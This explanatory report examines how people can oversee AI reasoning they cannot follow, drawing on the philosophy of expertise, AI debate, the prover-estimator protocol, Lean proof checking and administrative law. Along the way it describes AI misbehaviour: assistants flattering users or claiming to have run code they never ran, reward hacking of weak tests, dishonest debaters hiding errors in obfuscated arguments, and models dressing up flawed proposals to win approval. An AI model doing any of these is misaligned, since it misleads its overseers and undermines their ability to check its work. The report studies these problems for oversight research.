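The researchers tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as the assistant flattering the user or claiming to have run code it had not run. Given one conversation with such behaviour and one without, the observer ranked the first as more suspicious about 91 per cent of the time. An outside model that read the conversations was right 83 per cent of the time, and the assistant itself, when asked, was right 78 per cent of the time. Two larger models trained on the same questions but without access to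 the assistant's calculations scored only 68 and 65 per cent, so that access seems to matter. When the observer and the outside model could both reason before answering, they did about equally well.

The closest human equivalent is the confidential record that the Flemish doctors kept of their gut feelings. Nobody could check whether the doctors had those feelings, but researchers can check an observer's claims about what the assistant did and what it would have done if the question had been different. They can score the observer's account of why the assistant did it only by testing the predictions that follow from that account.

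## How can people check reasoning they cannot follow?

Most readers could not judge an AI model's reasons even from a perfectly honest account of them, just as most voters cannot judge a climate scientist's honest account of a computer model. People have long depended on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. They look at results, ask specialists whose own work relies on the answer, or listen to rivals criticize each other's arguments. In a few subjects, a machine can check every step of the reasoning.

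### Judging by results

Passengers who know nothing about aerodynamics can trust aircraft engineers because planes rarely crash. Nguyen calls this a *litmus test*, a success that people without expertise can recognise. Some litmus tests work on individuals. If someone claims to be an expert axe-thrower, you can ask them to hit a target. Aircraft provide a test of a whole field, and Nguyen argues in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* that trust in a field can extend to its methods of ranking and licensing its members.

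Questions that only an expert can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can work that out now, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if nobody watching understands her method. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice, though a juror has no chance to look up a witness's record.

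A litmus test has to pick out the real experts, and outsiders have to be able to tell that it does. They can easily be wrong about this. According to a popular story, wine experts are frauds because they can't tell red wine from white by taste. Nguyen replies that some white wines are rich and heavy and some reds are light and crisp, so only someone who knows little about wine would think this a fair test. (The tasters in the original experiment were undergraduates studying wine science, not seasoned professionals.)

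People may also redefine an activity to suit an easy test. Weight is easier to measure than health, so a fitness coach who promises weight loss can prove success to anyone. Clients who come to think of health as weight loss can then reliably find coaches who are good at helping people lose weight, although they first wanted help becoming healthier.

Software developers often judge AI by results, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed what it produced. But they found the agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut they took was to treat passing tests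 as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

These overseers could all read code. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers, and all used agents at least weekly, so the study can't show how common the shortcut is. Less experienced developers may well depend on it more.

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A payroll program might pass 200 tests and still pay people the wrong amount in a leap year. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. Reward hacking exploits such gaps.

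Other results arrive too late to serve as a check. If an AI system designs a store for nuclear waste, people may not find out for centuries whether the store leaks. Track records also go out of date quickly, since companies replace their models every few months and the record covers only the old model.

### Following a chain of trust

Theoretical physics produces nothing that a layperson can test directly. Nguyen suggests a way round this, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *indirect calibration*. Anyone can see that bridges stay up, which is a reason to trust engineers. Engineers rely on materials scientists, who rely on applied physicists and statisticians, who in turn rely on theoretical physicists. Neighbouring fields overlap enough for people in one to tell who is competent in the next.

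Goldman points out that Kitcher was describing how scientists assess each other, and that they start from their own opinions about the subject. A layperson has no such opinions, so her chain has to begin with a litmus test. Distrust can also spread along the chain. If every field that relied on some branch of economics began to fail its own tests, an outsider would have a reason to doubt that branch without reading any of it.

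When experts rely on one another's work, a successful result supports only the claims they used to produce it. Nuclear engineers depend on physicists' figures for how neutrons behave, so a working reactor is evidence for those figures, but not for what the same physicists say about the origin of the universe.

Some subjects may not connect to anything an outsider can test. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls them *cognitive islands* and suggests morality and art as likely examples. In these subjects, people have to choose their advisers using the same judgement they want help with. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a moral adviser will probably choose a bad one and end up with worse views. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest, because her flawed judgement also affects whom she trusts.

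### Can AI systems be links in the chain?

Developers already use AI models to check the work of other models, because people can't read it all. They might hope to build a chain in which people test one model on work they can judge, then use that model to evaluate a more capable one on work they can't.

Engineers who trust the wrong physicist may discover their mistake when the reactor doesn't work. An AI reviewer that approves a bad report may never be corrected. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent judged only by approval checks its work against a model of what its supervisor will accept, instead of against the task. When agents supervise agents, the errors in these models accumulate unnoticed. If each of five layers passed on the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, and errors never cancelled out, the person at the top would receive the right verdict only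 about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't always make the same mistakes. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time calls it sound. The odds that it is sound are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If three such reviewers call it sound and their errors are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that always give the same answer, the probability is still 80 per cent.

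In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds. For instance, a follower's agreement with her guru might add some evidence if she chose the guru carefully. Copies of a model haven't chosen each other, so this exception gives little reason to count them separately.

A chain also needs reviewers who can competently judge work for which there is no decisive test, such as a research plan. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether AI models can spot a flaw in such a plan. They reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers, made a copy of each with a small change that introduced a flaw in the method, and asked models which version was sounder. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9 per cent of 1,858 pairs. Some of its errors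 may have come from invalid pairs, which human checks suggested made up about 14 per cent of the total.

The models' answers often depended on which proposal came first. They also tended to choose flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A researcher could therefore get a bad experiment chosen by adding detail to it, and another model trained to get its proposals chosen might learn to do the same.

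Lumbroso proposes that agents record, for every important choice, what would have made them choose differently. Suppose an agent finds two versions of a file and keeps the newer one "because the older one refers to a page that no longer exists". A reviewer at any level can open the older file and check this without having to trust the reviewers in between. A second reader tests the whole record by using it to predict what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. The idea has had little testing. The three main examples come from Lumbroso's own projects, and none compares the method with an alternative.

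### Letting rival experts argue

Suppose a balcony collapses and two engineers testify in court. One blames rust in the steel, and the other blames the weight of the crowd. A juror who knows no engineering can't judge either explanation directly, but she can notice that the first engineer answers every objection while the second leaves several unanswered. She infers that the first engineer probably knows more and is therefore probably right, which Goldman calls *indirect argumentative justification*.

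The inference is risky because quick, fluent answers can come from coaching as well as knowledge. Nguyen says that jurors are notoriously bad at identifying real experts and tend to trust a show of confidence. But a juror who tried to settle the engineering question herself would probably do worse. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising, because the experts have training that she lacks.

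A novice can also ask who is paying the experts. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Asking about funding helps less when both engineers are working for a fee, or when everyone in a field has the same bias.

*AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to make the novice's task easier. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a piece of software:

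1. One system writes the new code.
2. The other claims that a certain function gives the wrong answer for a certain input.
3. The first works through the function step by step to show that the answer is right.
4. The second picks out one step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave that way.
5. The first cites the library's documentation.
6. The second replies that the version actually in use is different from the documented one.
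7. The judge looks up which version is in use.

The judge in this debate checks one narrow fact without reading the rest of the code, so she doesn't have to guess which side is more competent, as the juror did. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle very complex questions this way, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

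### Arguments too complex to refute

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can compute which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but still loses because it can't point to the mistake. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

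An earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. This gives up the main benefit of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the full argument.

In the *prover-estimator* protocol, introduced in 2025, the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

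In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can say that each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. To win, the prover has to pick a step where that estimate is badly wrong. On average it can't, because it doesn't know which step is false either. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from a mistake that no one can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to its opponent's.

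A suitable argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates can't overturn the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion needs all 100 steps to be right. If each is 99 per cent likely to be right and errors are independent, the argument is only about 37 per cent likely to hold (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so an honest prover could lose with a correct argument. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100 steps to be right, the same doubts would hardly matter. The protocol rejects all unstable arguments, true or false, because it doesn't provide a way to distinguish them. This makes it safer but less useful, and an honest prover has to look for a more stable argument.

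The proofs also assume that complex questions break down into smaller ones and that the judge gets the smallest ones right. A dispute about which version of a software library is in use can be reduced to a question the judge can answer, but a dispute about whether a hospital treats patients fairly might not be. Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these experiments, but the results are little evidence of how well a layperson would judge.

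An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. A proof checker can catch errors like this without relying on anyone to notice them.

### Proofs that a machine can check

People have used mechanical checking in public decisions before. A congressman could check the Army Corps of Engineers' arithmetic, but not the estimates and values behind it.

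A proof checker such as Lean can check a logical proof regardless of who wrote it or whether any human understands it. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

If an AI system submits a 500-page proof that no mathematician has time to read, Lean can still confirm that it is correct.

Nguyen once used number theory as an example of a subject with no litmus test, since an outsider can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The proof assistant Lean can supply such a test for any proof written in its language. An outsider still has to trust the program, but the part that checks proofs is small, and many people have examined it.

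Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts its customers by age, and the formal requirement is only that no customer on the final list is younger than the one before. A program that always returned an empty list would meet it. The company must also require that every customer appear exactly once. A mathematician likewise has to check that the formal version of a theorem defines every term in it correctly. These checks take training, but they involve far less reading than checking a whole proof.

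Most of the judgements in this report have no formal version. Nobody can state in Lean that a baby looks ill, or that a robber deserves 12 months in prison rather than 15. A proof could show that a program follows a hospital's rule for admitting babies, but not that the rule is good.

Mathematicians may learn very little even from a correct proof. Outsiders can easily see that a problem has been solved, but only mathematicians can tell whether the proof has given them new ideas. Anyone who judged mathematics by the number of solved problems might make the same mistake as the clients who came to think of health as weight loss. How much this matters depends on why someone wanted the proof. An engineer may need to know only that a theorem is true, but a mathematician who hopes to use its ideas elsewhere has to understand why it is true, which she can't learn just from Lean accepting the proof.

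### What should a government have to explain?

When governments use AI to make decisions about people, they can seldom offer a proof, and the results may be slow or hard to see. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory in which American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

The European Union's data protection law established a right to an explanation, and one popular way to provide it is a *counterfactual*, which tells people what would have changed the decision. For example, an applicant might learn that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. A counterfactual is easy to understand and doesn't require the government to reveal how its program works.

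Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that telling people what to change to get a different decision helps them get what they want but also gives the state more power over them. Suppose a computer program used in child protection tells parents that they can have their child back if they move to a new home. They have little choice but to try, even though they can't see why moving would help or question whether it should be necessary. If a human official gave the same advice, the parents could argue with her.

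Lumbroso also wants decisions to include the condition that would have changed them, but so that a third party can test it. The parents receive the condition as an instruction and cannot test it.

Governments could instead publish full technical details. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document their models' design and parameters. Pamuk objects that ordinary people can't use this information, so publishing it mostly gives power to the AI experts who can interpret it, many of whom work for private companies. Nguyen makes the same point about an economist who puts raw spreadsheets online.

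Even someone who understood a program's technical details might not learn whether its decisions were right. Suppose a hospital uses a program that gives extra care to the patients predicted to cost the most. A complete technical account would show this, but not whether cost is a fair measure of medical need. The hospital could be asked to justify each decision on medical grounds, however the program made it. That would help a patient who wants to know if she is getting the right treatment, but it would be much less useful to one who suspects discrimination, because a good medical argument for a decision may have nothing to do with how the program made it.

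Pamuk thinks governments should justify an AI system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. In 2025, the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and about 1,400 students reportedly lost their visas in the first six weeks. Publishing the phrases the program looks for would mainly help students avoid them. To justify the system, the government would have to defend what it counts as support for terrorism and say who is harmed when the system makes mistakes. Voters can judge those answers without knowing anything about AI.

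Caputo is wary of simply demanding more explanation from agencies, because American law has done so for decades and the explanations have become overwhelming. Revising a single limit on air pollution took the government three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction to the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted that when a technical case got him "so confused," he went with the agency.

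Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and a significant change to the model would trigger a new legal process. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so oversight need not become more expensive with every case. Inspection can also reveal patterns that explanations of individual decisions do not show. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges treated identical computer-generated risk scores differently along racial lines. Economists could see this only by analysing many cases together.

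But courts would have to trust the auditors, and an audit measures a system against a standard without showing that the standard is fair. It also does little for someone whose case went wrong. If an audit found that the visa program was right 98 per cent of the time, about 28 of those 1,400 students would still have lost their visas by mistake, and each would need somebody to look at what she had posted.
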